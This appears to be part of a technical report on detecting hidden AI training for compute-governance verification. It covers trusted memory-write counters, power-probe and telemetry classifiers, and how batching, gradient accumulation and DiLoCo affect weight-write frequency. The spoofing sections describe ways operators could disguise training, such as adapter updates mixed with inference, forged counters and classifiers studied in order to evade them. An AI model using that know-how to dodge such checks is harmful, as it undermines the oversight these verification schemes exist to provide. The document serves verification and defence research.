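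The test uses the same principle as the timed memory challenge Cankaya proposed, and it shows that the timing can work on a real chip. It distinguishes HBM from the host's memory, which is easier than distinguishing one server's memory from another's. The test barely slows a model that fits in the remaining memory, but on an 80 GB chip only 20 GB remains. That would rule out many legitimate uses but still leave an operator enough room to train a model with about 1.1 billion parameters, at 18 bytes each and before counting activations.

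None of the four tests counts writes. A late answer shows that another workload was using the chip or its memory, but that workload could be serving or training. Monfared and colleagues ran their tests alongside inference, not training. They also haven't set thresholds for lateness, so they give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. A verifier could use the tests to check whether a supposedly idle chip is in use, or to limit how much memory is free for hidden work.

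### What a trusted counter would require

To rely on a write counter, a verifier would need a register that the operator can't alter, a way to link writes to the weights, and signed readings. As far as published work shows, nobody has built a counter with these features. Monfared and colleagues say that even the H100 has no sealed logging, and that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

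The register would have to count upward only and keep its value when the chip loses power. O'Gara and colleagues include such monotonic counters, along with secure meters and tamper proofing, among the components that hardware-based verification might use. The register would also have to be large enough not to overflow quickly. An H100 writing at its full memory speed would produce about 100 billion sector writes per second. A single 32-bit register would return to zero after 41 milliseconds, so an operator could hide a write by letting the register wrap around. A 64-bit register would take more than five years to overflow.

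To link writes to the weights, the chip could keep a count for each page, the unit in which it allocates memory. An H100 has about 40,000 pages if each is 2 MB, so a 64-bit count for each would take up about 320 kilobytes. Storing one bit per page, set at the first write, would take only 5 kilobytes, but the verifier would learn whether a page had been written to, not how many times. Ordinary processors already keep a similar bit, called a dirty bit, for memory management. The operating system can clear that bit, but a trusted counter would have to let only the verifier do so.

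Per-page write counts would work well with the digests described earlier. The operator would say which pages hold the declared model, and the verifier would hash them once to confirm it. If the counts for those pages had not changed by the next visit, the same model must have been there the whole time. An operator who trained in those pages and then restored the original would have raised the counts. After a legitimate reload, the verifier would hash the pages again.

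Counting reads would make it harder for an operator to keep the declared model as a decoy, which page counts alone would not expose. A dense model has to be read in full for every decode step, so a chip that is busy but hardly reads the declared pages is not serving that model. The operator could respond with useless reads, which would use up bandwidth, or could serve the declared model while training another. The verifier would then have to examine writes to the rest of the memory, which happen constantly even in normal serving.

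The chip would also have to sign each reading together with its own identity and a random number chosen by the verifier. Without the random number, an operator could save a reading from a quiet period and submit it again later. The signing key would need protection from physical attack. Confidential Computing, Nvidia's existing security mode for the H100, may not be enough, because Nvidia does not intend it to withstand advanced physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues also cite researchers who broke similar protections at low cost.

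A signed count would reveal much less than a copy of the weights, but it could still harm the operator. In permitted training, the time between bursts of writes shows how long each optimizer step takes. From this, a rival who knew the cluster's speed could estimate the product of the model's size and its batch size. The verifier could limit the leak by reading only daily totals, which would still show whether a serving chip had rewritten its weights.

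O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes to AI hardware take a long time to reach commercial production. A trusted write counter would be available only on future chips, unless existing chips turn out to have suitable circuits that a firmware update could activate.

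## Detecting the optimizer update from power draw and telemetry

Inspectors can measure how much electricity existing chips draw. Two experiments published in 2026 tried to recognize training from power draw and similar measurements. One used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables, and the other used the measurements that Nvidia chips report about themselves. Neither method can detect a write to memory, but the probe comes closer because the optimizer update produces a distinct pattern in the current.

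### A probe on the power cables

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the cables that supply a single H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory. They made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 cover 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each run ten times in each of four modes: inference, training of all weights, adapter training, and training with gradient accumulation. The other 250 cover 25 non-AI conditions, such as sorting numbers or leaving the chip idle.

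Gargiulo and Kulp reduced each recording to 30 numbers, most of which describe how the signal's strength is spread over different frequencies. They fitted a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate AI work from other work first, then training from inference. None of the 30 numbers depends on the absolute strength of the current, so the classifier can't identify training just by its higher power draw.

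On models left out of the fitting, the classifier assigned 97 percent of recordings to the correct one of the three classes. Always guessing "training" would have been right for 55 percent. Nearly all the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95 percent with only one in 256 of the original samples, so a much slower instrument would probably be enough.

### Why the update stands out

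The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. These circuits are mostly idle during the optimizer update, which is limited by memory speed. An H200 can do roughly 200 operations in the time its memory takes to move one byte, while Adam needs only about a dozen operations per parameter.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the lean recipe that Kukreja and colleagues describe moves 128 GB per update. At the H200's full memory speed of 4.8 TB per second, this would take 27 milliseconds, while the basic version of Adam that they tested would take about a tenth of a second. The signal in the current weakens during the update. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how far it fell below its typical level over any 20-millisecond window. It hardly fell in the forward and backward passes, but it typically fell by about two-thirds in a set of recordings where a small update interrupted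 a long stretch of inference.

The signal also weakens when a chip is idle, but the frequencies differ. During an update, the remaining signal is mainly below 10 kHz, while high-frequency noise dominates the signal from an idle chip.

The probe doesn't respond to steady current, so the dip is a drop in the current's rapid fluctuations, and the drop in average power may be much smaller. That probably helps explain why slower meters register so little of it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a single A100's power through NVML during training. The repeating cycle of training steps changed the chip's draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts, or 0.4 percent.

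A dip shows that the chip is moving data instead of calculating, but not that it is writing new weights. Decode is also limited by memory speed, and its memory traffic is almost all reads. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain no decode, because the models processed prompts in a loop, with the same batch sizes as in ordinary training. This made the test harder in one way, since prompt processing resembles the forward pass of training more closely than decode does. But the recordings don't show whether a server that switches between prompts and decode would produce similar dips.

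### Updates rarer than the recording

Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete optimizer update, which is the most important limit for an inspector of large training runs. With gradient accumulation, most models processed four microbatches per update, but Gargiulo and Kulp reduced this to two or three for three models so that a full cycle would fit into five seconds. The study therefore doesn't show how well the classifier recognizes training when a recording contains no update.

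In the Apertus 70B run, a step took about 12 seconds. If the update took a tenth of a second, a five-second recording started at a random moment would have only a 41 percent chance of containing all of it. The classifier might still recognize the backward pass, which inference lacks, but nobody has tested this.

A longer recording would include the update, but the update would take up less than 1 percent of it. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier did worst on disguised recordings in which the update took up a similar share, about 1 percent of five seconds. It did poorly because its 30 numbers describe the recording as a whole. Detection improved greatly when Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate check for the dip. For large runs, a detector that checks continuously for dips may work better than one that classifies whole recordings.

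Large runs also divide the update among many chips. If the work were split 64 ways, as it can be in a run like Apertus, each chip would finish its part in about 2 milliseconds, much less than the 20 milliseconds over which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the dip. But the chips would also have to exchange gradients and new weights over the network, and waiting for that exchange could create a separate quiet period. The experiment used a single chip, which has no such exchange, so it can't show which effect is larger.

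### Telemetry once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used data sampled much less often, but from a far wider range of chips and workloads. Their nine signals are power, temperature, two clock speeds, memory in use, the shares of time the processor and the memory are busy, and traffic in each direction between chip and host. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop GPU to the B200, using up to eight chips at a time. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

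Their classifier, also a random forest, correctly labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows as training or not training. It was more than 99 percent accurate even on chip models left out of the fitting. This gives some reason to hope that the probe, which Gargiulo and Kulp tried on only one chip, would also work on others.

None of the nine signals isolates weight writes, and one reading per second is too slow to follow an update that lasts a tenth of a second. The classifier relies instead on broader patterns, such as periodic changes in power draw and the way memory fills at the start of a job. The classifier is evidence that training can be detected from outside, but not that the detection depends on weight writes.

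Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become the most dependable clue as operators learn to disguise the others. Because of the backward pass, training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread this energy over time but can't avoid using it. But an inspector who sees only these signals doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. An inference server that processes three times as many tokens would use about as much energy as the training job.

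Rahman and Tajdari also checked whether a single ratio could identify training. Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves, is high in training and low in decode. But of 286 non-training setups on an H100, 101 fell within the range for training, and some prompt processing matched training almost exactly. The whole-chip read-write ratio has the same weakness. They concluded that a classifier has to use how the signals change over time.

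False alarms would be a practical problem in continuous monitoring. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the windows without training. With a new window every 30 seconds, a chip that never trained would set off 88 alarms a day if the errors were spread evenly. An inspector could act only on repeated alarms or set a stricter threshold, but either change would miss more real training.

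### The spoofing objection

Before either experiment, Scher and Thiergart doubted that inspectors could rely on outside measurements of this kind. They wrote that many such methods "appear easily spoofable" by a state, which could, for example, accept 20 percent slower training to make it look like inference.

Both experiments included training that the researchers had disguised, and the classifiers caught most of it. The fairest test uses disguises the classifier has never seen, because a state would not share its methods in advance. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise this way. Detection averaged 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent when they included cases where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp's paper gives the average for unseen disguises as 98.2 percent, but in the original paper that figure is the accuracy over the whole collection.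 Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 percent or more.

Small adapter updates mixed with inference were the hardest to detect in both studies. An adapter has few weights to update, so its update is short. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43 percent of this training. Gargiulo and Kulp's detected between 48 and 88 percent, and at least 98 percent with the added check for the dip. This is the best evidence so far that the update itself is useful to an inspector, because it revealed training when the rest of the recording looked like inference. But Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the check would raise no false alarms on their own ordinary recordings, and it could still raise them on new recordings from a real server.

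The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study also reduced training throughput by 28 to 69 percent, compared with training all the weights openly. That is a larger loss than Scher and Thiergart supposed, and most of the attempts still failed. However, a determined state could accept the delay. The 16-day Apertus continuation would take 22 days at a 28 percent loss and 52 days at a 69 percent loss. The delay would matter more to a company racing its competitors than to a government with spare chips.

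So spoofing is harder than Scher and Thiergart feared, at least with the methods tried so far, which came from small research teams using standard software. Rahman and Tajdari did not test an operator who writes custom low-level code for the chip, which a well-resourced state could do. When they let the evader study the classifier, up to 94 percent of the disguised training escaped detection until they refitted the classifier with examples of that training. An inspector would therefore need to keep the classifier secret and keep updating it.

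### Comparing a chip with its approved work

Scher and Thiergart suggested a way to make spoofing harder. An inspector would get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that the chip was running approved work, and record its power draw. Later, the inspector could compare new power readings with that record without seeing the code again. An operator hiding training would then have to imitate the power draw of specific approved work, which is harder than making training look like inference in general.

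Kimpson tested this on an H200 with a similar probe and 23.4 hours of recordings. He fitted a detector only to approved work, which consisted of prompt processing, decode and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time.

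An alarm from this detector shows only that the chip is doing something that isn't on the approved list. Non-AI work set it off as reliably as training did. A run that discarded every update also set it off, so an inspector can't use the detector to determine whether any new weights were kept. Kimpson also left out windows that contained only part of an optimizer step, so his results have the same gap as Gargiulo and Kulp's for runs with rare updates.

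Recording the approved work properly is difficult. A detector given a short recording from one day raised alarms on 29 percent of the same decode work on other days. If the inspector forgot to record a permitted kind of work, the detector could raise alarms almost constantly whenever the chip did it. It would be worse if the operator trained during the recording, because the detector could then accept hidden training without any sign that something was wrong. Someone the inspector trusts would have to watch the recording being made.

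Kimpson also used his own recordings to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one fitted only to ordinary workloads detected no training in one of the three runs where training was hidden beside inference. The one also fitted to disguised workloads detected training in all three, but it labeled all of the approved prompt processing as training too. His model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than theirs, and he sampled the current more slowly, so some loss of accuracy was likely. Still, 97 percent accuracy on one set of recordings does not guarantee similar accuracy on another, even with the same type of chip.

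### From one chip to a data center

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the inspector can trust the chip's own readings. Using the inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but the inspector has to get into the building, attach it and make sure nobody tampers with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

Neither experiment shows how large a training run is, and power readings alone are a poor guide to this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure fell to about 6 percent under the tightest conditions, which included rerunning the declared work.

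A meter on the supply to a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. It would not show individual optimizer updates, but the chips in a synchronized run all calculate and then communicate at the same time, so the building's power rises and falls with each training step. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector that tracks this rhythm found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second. In tests with a very small model, the most effective disguises the team found required about two to four times the normal amount of computation to reach the same result.

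The rhythm is even less specific to weight writes than the dip in a single chip's current. A data center that runs inference in large synchronized batches could produce a similar rhythm, and equipment that protects the electricity grid from sudden swings in power draw could smooth out the rhythm from training. The detector also searched only a limited range of rhythms. The simulated runs completed a step every 0.7 to 2 seconds, but the Apertus 70B run, at 12 seconds per step, would have been too slow to fall within that range.

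## Gradient accumulation, large batches and local updates

An operator who wants to hide training from a write counter or a power probe would want to update the weights as rarely as possible. Developers have long had a similar goal because the chips in a large run have to exchange data and wait for one another at each update. They can sum gradients over more microbatches, use larger batches, or let groups of chips train separately and combine their results occasionally. Their published results roughly show how rare weight writes could become and what an operator would give up to achieve this.

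### What gradient accumulation leaves behind

As in the Apertus example, a chip that accumulates gradients adds them up over several microbatches before it updates its weights. It keeps the sums in a buffer, a, with one entry for each of its parameters. For M microbatches with gradients g₁ to g_M, the chip computes

a ← 0

a ← a + gⱼ, once for each microbatch j

w ← optimizer(w, a/M)

The weights w stay fixed until the last line, because all M gradients must be computed with the same weights. The middle line overwrites the whole buffer M times.

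In the Apertus 70B run, each chip spent about 0.37 seconds on a microbatch, with 32 microbatches per 12-second step. Each chip would hold 8.75 GB of 32-bit gradient sums alongside its 4.4 GB of weights. The table shows what one such chip would write in an hour if the operator changed only the number of microbatches per update. It leaves out the time that updates take, which would matter only in the top row.

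| Microbatches per update | Updates per hour | Weights written | Gradient sums written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 | 42 TB | 84 TB |
| 32 | 300 | 1.3 TB | 84 TB |
| 320 | 30 | 0.13 TB | 84 TB |
| 3,200 | 3 | 0.013 TB | 84 TB |

Gradient accumulation lets the operator make weight writes as infrequent as they like, but the chip still overwrites a gradient buffer twice the size of its weights more than twice a second. Ordinary serving has no equivalent, since a KV cache grows by adding entries. The gradient buffer has a fixed size set by the model, and the chip rewrites all of it at regular intervals. An inspector with a write count for every page of memory could probably recognize this pattern, but would miss it by counting writes only in the declared weight region.

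One way the operator can make the buffer less conspicuous is to store the sums at 16 bits, which halves its size. But 16-bit numbers are imprecise, so adding a gradient to a sum several hundred times as large may not change the sum. This method therefore works worst when the operator accumulates over very many microbatches.

Processing more sequences at once reduces the number of additions but requires the chip to save more activations. By the rough count used earlier for Apertus, the saved activations for all 32 sequences would take 172 GB, more than twice the memory of an H100.

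The operator could also send the gradients to the host computer and add them up there. At 64 GB per second, sending 8.75 GB takes about 0.14 seconds, so the link could keep up with the microbatches. The gradients would still pass through a small buffer in HBM, and the chip would send out an average of 23 GB per second throughout the run. An inspector could see this traffic in Nvidia's standard monitoring data, without a write counter.

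### How sharding changes the buffer

In the Apertus layout, each chip computes gradients only for the weights it holds. With fully sharded data parallelism, each chip computes gradients for every layer but permanently keeps only its own shard's sums. If 64 chips shared the 70B model this way, each would keep 4.4 GB of sums instead of the 280 GB needed for the whole model.

The lasting buffer is smaller, but the chip writes more in total. For every microbatch, it writes 280 GB of gathered weights and another 140 GB of 16-bit gradients, which go layer by layer into a temporary buffer before the chips pool them. The chip then adds its share of the pooled gradients to the 4.4 GB of sums. An inspector would therefore find even more weight-sized traffic per microbatch than in the Apertus layout, though less of it would be at addresses that keep the same use over time.

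Sharding also removes one of the usual benefits of accumulation. Chips that keep complete gradient sums for the weights they compute with can pool them with other copies of the model once, after the last microbatch, so network traffic falls along with the number of updates. Chips that keep only a shard of the sums have to pool their gradients after every microbatch, because the full 280 GB doesn't fit in memory.

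Accumulation on its own doesn't reduce the number of updates in a run. If the operator keeps the batch size fixed and uses fewer chips, each chip processes more microbatches per update, and the updates are further apart. A single copy of the Apertus model on 32 chips would take about 13 minutes to process a batch of 16.8 million tokens, and 2.8 years to finish the 120,000 steps that 2,048 chips could complete in 16 days. To write new weights fewer times in total, the operator has to use larger batches.

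### Steps and data

Each training example gives a slightly different gradient, and the average over a batch estimates the gradient for all possible training data. In a small batch, chance differences between examples make the estimate very noisy, so adding examples makes each step much more useful. This benefit becomes small once the batch is large enough for the average to be accurate.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. They approximated the effect of a single step and found that the best possible improvement from a batch of size B is

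largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B)

B_noise, the gradient noise scale, is roughly the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared length of the true gradient. A batch of that size gives half the improvement of an infinitely large one. Averaging over a whole run, they obtained

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of optimizer steps a run takes to reach a chosen level of performance, and S_min is the fewest steps that could reach it with any batch size. E is the number of training examples the run processes on the way (for a language model, tokens), and E_min is the fewest that could be enough. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min/S_min. Since E equals B times S, the relation can be split into two simpler ones:

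S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

The amount of computation is proportional to E, so the second line also gives the cost.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Data, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

An operator who raises the batch size from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps from 2 to 1.1 times the minimum, a reduction of 45 percent. The data processed rises from 2 to 11 times its minimum, so the run needs 5.5 times as much computation. Another tenfold increase removes only 8 percent of the remaining steps and multiplies the computation by about nine. Increases below the critical size save more steps for less added computation. Going from one-tenth of the critical size to the full size removes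 82 percent of the steps and requires less than twice the data.

McCandlish and colleagues tested their theory on eight tasks, from recognizing images to playing Dota 2, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. But in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that it underestimated the critical batch size of OLMo, a newer family of open language models, by several orders of magnitude. The relation between steps and data doesn't depend on the noise scale, so researchers can still train models at several batch sizes, record how many steps and tokens each needs, and fit S_min and E_min to the results.

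### The fewest steps for a large run

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, did this at the chip company Cerebras. Their experiments covered about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. The relation fitted well except for very small batches, and the critical batch size depended on the amount of training data, not on the size of the model. Converted to tokens, their formula is

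B_crit ≈ 96 × D^0.462

where D is the minimum number of tokens the run needs, the same quantity as E_min. Ten times as much data raises the critical batch size about 2.9 times. The minimum number of steps is D divided by B_crit, so it grows about 3.5 times. Larger runs can use larger batches, but they still can't avoid taking more steps.

An older experiment supports the formula at a smaller scale. Bergsma and colleagues calculate a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens for BERT, a 2018 language model trained on 85 billion tokens. Other researchers had earlier reported that doubling BERT's batch size to 131,072 sequences, or 16.8 million tokens, gave no further speedup.

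The first Apertus 70B model is a suitable example of a large run, with estimated computation corresponding to about 15 trillion tokens. If every batch had 16.8 million tokens, the run took about 890,000 steps. According to the formula, reaching the same result would take at least about 13 trillion tokens, and the critical batch size is about 110 million tokens. The minimum number of steps would then be about 118,000. The next table applies the relation to larger batches, assuming the 4,096 chips process tokens at the same average speed as in the original run.

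| | Original batch | Critical batch | 10 times critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 16.8 million | 110 million | 1.1 billion |
| Steps | 890,000 | 236,000 | 130,000 |
| Tokens processed | 15 trillion | 26 trillion | 143 trillion |
| Time on 4,096 chips | 90 days | 156 days | 2.3 years |
| Average time between steps | 8.7 s | 57 s | 9.5 min |

The operator could finish the most extreme version in 90 days by using nearly ten times as many chips, but the steps would then be only a minute apart. A run of at least 118,000 steps that has to finish in 90 days can't average more than 66 seconds between steps, however many chips it uses. Allowing a full year raises that limit to about four and a half minutes.

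Gaps this long would defeat the five-second power recordings described earlier, because most recordings would contain no update. A continuously running counter would still detect the updates, and comparing digests would still show that the weights had changed, since this requires only one change between checks. The extra computation would also make the run easier to find under Shavit's sampling plan, which needs fewer inspections for larger runs.

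These figures involve a lot of extrapolation. The longest run in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments used 549 billion tokens, about one twenty-fourth of the minimum assumed here, and they trained it at only one batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) provides the best check. Its formula for the critical batch size, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, comes from quite different experiments. The paper defines the critical size as the point where a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum. Bergsma and colleagues use 100 percent, so they multiply the formula's result by five for comparison. For the Apertus run, this gives a minimum of about 80,000 steps. The two estimates agree fairly well, given how far both are extrapolated.

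Most developers have little reason to get close to the minimum number of weight writes. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) treats the second formula as a ceiling, subtracting 20 percent from the critical batch size and rounding down to a power of two. An honest developer would therefore usually write the weights several times more often than necessary.

### Does the minimum survive newer research?

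The relation from 2018 has a known flaw. It implies that the smaller the batch, the less data a run needs, so the most economical batch would contain a single example. In practice, very small batches make the result worse. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposes a formula that avoids this. It predicts the final loss, a measure of the model's errors, as

loss = E₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

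where N is the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and K the number of steps. The other letters are constants fitted to training runs. For a fixed amount of data, a larger M means a smaller K, so the last two terms pull in opposite directions and the best batch size is somewhere in between.

The formula still implies a minimum number of steps, because an infinitely large batch removes the third term but the last term shrinks only with more steps. Schaipp also finds that the number of steps needed to reach a given loss hardly depends on model size, which agrees with the Cerebras results.

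His fit puts the best batch size for 15 trillion tokens of data at about 19 million tokens, close to the Apertus batch. Earlier formulas listed in his paper give between 7 million and 100 million for the same amount of data. He estimates that the largest batch size that wastes at most 5 percent of the computation is about four times the smallest. If the best size is near the middle of that range, an operator could roughly halve the number of weight writes by using 5 percent more computation, but further reductions would soon require larger increases.

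Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a more serious departure from the old relation. Many developers now keep the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only near the end. During the constant phase, runs with small batches need less data to reach a high loss, but more data to reach a low one. A larger batch can therefore save both steps and data for part of the range, which the 2018 relation rules out. The team's replacement formula has three parts, and when the number of steps is close to its minimum, the data needed is

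E = b₁/(S − S_min) + b₀

where b₁ and b₀ are fitted constants. As S approaches S_min, the data needed still grows without limit. The evidence comes from models with up to 1 billion parameters and at most 120 billion tokens, so it doesn't provide a better estimate of S_min for a run like Apertus.

The batch size can change during training. Merrill and colleagues took OLMo checkpoints from different points in training, trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that didn't noticeably raise the loss. That size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and leveled off at about 16.8 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling them twice, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model in 43 percent fewer steps than the original run, with a slightly lower loss.

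They used a stricter standard than Bergsma and colleagues, one that allows almost no loss of efficiency, so the two critical batch sizes aren't directly comparable. But if the leveling off continued in longer runs, the critical batch size would stop growing with the amount of data. The minimum number of steps would then rise faster than the estimates above assume, and an operator would find it harder to hide training.

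*Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) recommends increasing the batch size much later, after about 70 percent of the tokens. Its experiments included a run on 1 trillion tokens in which the batch size doubled once. Doubling at 70 percent removes only 15 percent of the steps. With either schedule, weight writes become less frequent during the run, so an inspector can't assume that the interval between writes measured in the first week will still apply in the last.

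### Optimizers that take fewer steps

S_min also depends on the optimizer. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, needs 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows with larger batches. At a fixed batch size, the number of steps falls by the same percentage. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also found that Muon generally needed fewer steps than AdamW, a common version of Adam, to reach the same loss at a given batch size.

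In *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) achieved a much larger reduction in steps using the Gauss-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. With very large batches, it reached a target loss in 54 steps, compared with 292 for SOAP, one of the best existing optimizers. The models had at most 150 million parameters, and all the runs started from a model already trained briefly with AdamW.

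A reduction of this size would matter to an inspector if it carried over to large models, but each of the 54 steps contains many smaller ones. The method keeps the current weights fixed and builds a simplified version of the model around them. It then uses Muon to adjust a trial set of weights for the simplified model, with a fresh part of the batch for each adjustment. Finally, it sets how far the real weights move toward the trial set. The real weights therefore change rarely, while the chip repeatedly rewrites a second set of the same size.

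Abreu and colleagues say the method has substantial computational overhead, and they present it as a way to study the limits of optimization, not as a practical optimizer. Someone might still find a method that gets most of the benefit with less computation. The estimate of 80,000 to 118,000 steps applies to optimizers similar to those in current use, and a better optimizer could lower it.

### Training in separate groups

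The third approach started as a way to train one model in several places. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange gradients at every step, which requires very fast connections, so the chips are usually in one building. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides the chips into groups, called workers, that can be far apart because they rarely exchange data.

The method has two levels of updates. At the start of a round, each of k workers receives a copy of the shared weights θ. Worker i then trains its own copy, θᵢ, on its own share of the data, using AdamW for H ordinary optimizer steps. These are the inner steps, and H was 500 in the main experiment. At the end of the round, the workers compare their results with the weights they started from and compute the average difference:

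Δ = average over all workers of (θ − θᵢ)

The outer step updates θ by treating Δ as a gradient and applying Nesterov momentum, a form of gradient descent that also moves partly in the direction of earlier updates. All the workers then receive the new θ and begin another round.

The main experiment used eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model that the team had already trained in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. The table compares 64,000 further steps of DiLoCo with the alternatives. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

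| Method | Weight updates per worker | Exchanges between workers | Relative time | Relative data | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 64,000 | None | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eightfold batch, eight workers | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1 | 8 | 15.30 |
| Eightfold batch by accumulation, one worker | 64,000 | None | 8 | 8 | 15.30 |
| Eight times as many updates, one worker | 512,000 | None | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |
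| DiLoCo, eight workers | 64,000 inner, 128 outer | 128 | 1 | 8 | 15.02 |

DiLoCo gave a better result than ordinary training with a batch eight times as large, and its workers exchanged data 500 times less often. Perplexity was only 2.9 percent higher when they exchanged data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50. Adding workers helped, but the benefit was small beyond eight.

In DiLoCo, the shared weights are updated only once every 500 steps, but each worker rewrites its own copy at every inner step because the next gradient has to come from the latest local weights. Each worker in the experiment updated its weights 64,000 times, as often as in ordinary training, and also received new weights from 128 outer steps. DiLoCo therefore reduces network traffic without reducing local weight writes. An inspector with a counter or a power probe on any one chip would see no drop in how often the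 weights are updated.

### Streaming DiLoCo and larger models

Workers in the original method exchange all their weights at once and have to wait for the exchange to finish. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times, so that each one still went through H inner steps between exchanges. The workers kept training while a fragment was in transit, then combined the result with the local updates they had made in the meantime. The team also compressed the differences to 4 bits per parameter before sending them.

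In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to 250 billion tokens, Streaming DiLoCo matched ordinary training. On the longest run, both methods reached a loss of 2.45, but workers exchanged 11 TB with Streaming DiLoCo and 4,418 TB with ordinary training. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 12-second steps, exchanging 4-bit weight differences once every 100 steps would require each worker to send an average of about 230 megabits per second. Sending 16-bit gradients at every step would require about 93 gigabits per second.

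Local updates would leave an inspector far less evidence of training in the traffic between data centers. Low traffic wouldn't show that a data center is only serving models, because its chips might still be rewriting their weights every few seconds.

The method also keeps a second copy of the model in memory that could mislead an inspector. Each worker has to store the shared weights from the start of the round to compute the differences, as well as the momentum for the outer step. Together these raise the memory needed for weights and optimizer state by two-thirds. With 12-second steps and an exchange every 500 steps, the saved weights stay unchanged for 100 minutes at a time. If an operator directed an inspector to that copy, a counter covering only the copy would record very few writes, though digests of it taken days apart would still show that the weights had changed.

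Douillard and colleagues suggest keeping that copy in the host computer's memory and loading one fragment at a time, which would add only about 2 percent to the contents of HBM for a model with 100 billion parameters. The weights being trained have to stay accessible to the chip, which rewrites them at every inner step.

The evidence for larger models is encouraging but limited. Douillard and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and found that Streaming DiLoCo with 100 inner steps was slightly worse than ordinary training for small models, but improved faster as the models grew. They also cite another team that used the original DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of DiLoCo scaling laws, makes a stronger claim in its title. None of these tests is close in scale to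 a 70-billion-parameter run on trillions of tokens.

Some of the improvements also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which presents a rival method, tested the overlapping exchanges without dividing the model into fragments. With 1.5 billion parameters, training became unstable and failed after about 900 steps, or about 500 with settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The fragments seem to be necessary for stability, although the test used a reimplementation because the original code wasn't public.

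An operator could combine all three methods, for example by having each distant worker accumulate gradients over a large batch before each inner step. The workers would then exchange little data and update their weights less often, but they would still need enough inner steps to train the model and would still rewrite their gradient sums for every microbatch. The following table compares each method on its own.

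| Method | Weight writes | Other writes | Network traffic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient accumulation with the same batch on fewer chips | Same number, further apart | Gradient sums rewritten for every microbatch | Lower, unless the chips shard their gradients | Training takes proportionally longer |
| Larger batches | Fewer, down to a minimum of perhaps 80,000 to 118,000 in the Apertus example | Gradients and activations increase with the data processed | Lower, unless the chips pool gradients for every microbatch | Modest below the critical batch size, then very high |
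| DiLoCo and its successors | As many as in ordinary training, plus those from outer steps | Shared copy and its momentum rewritten at each outer step | Hundreds of times lower between workers | Extra memory; little or no loss of quality in tests on small models |

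## Adapters and reinforcement learning: training that changes few stored values

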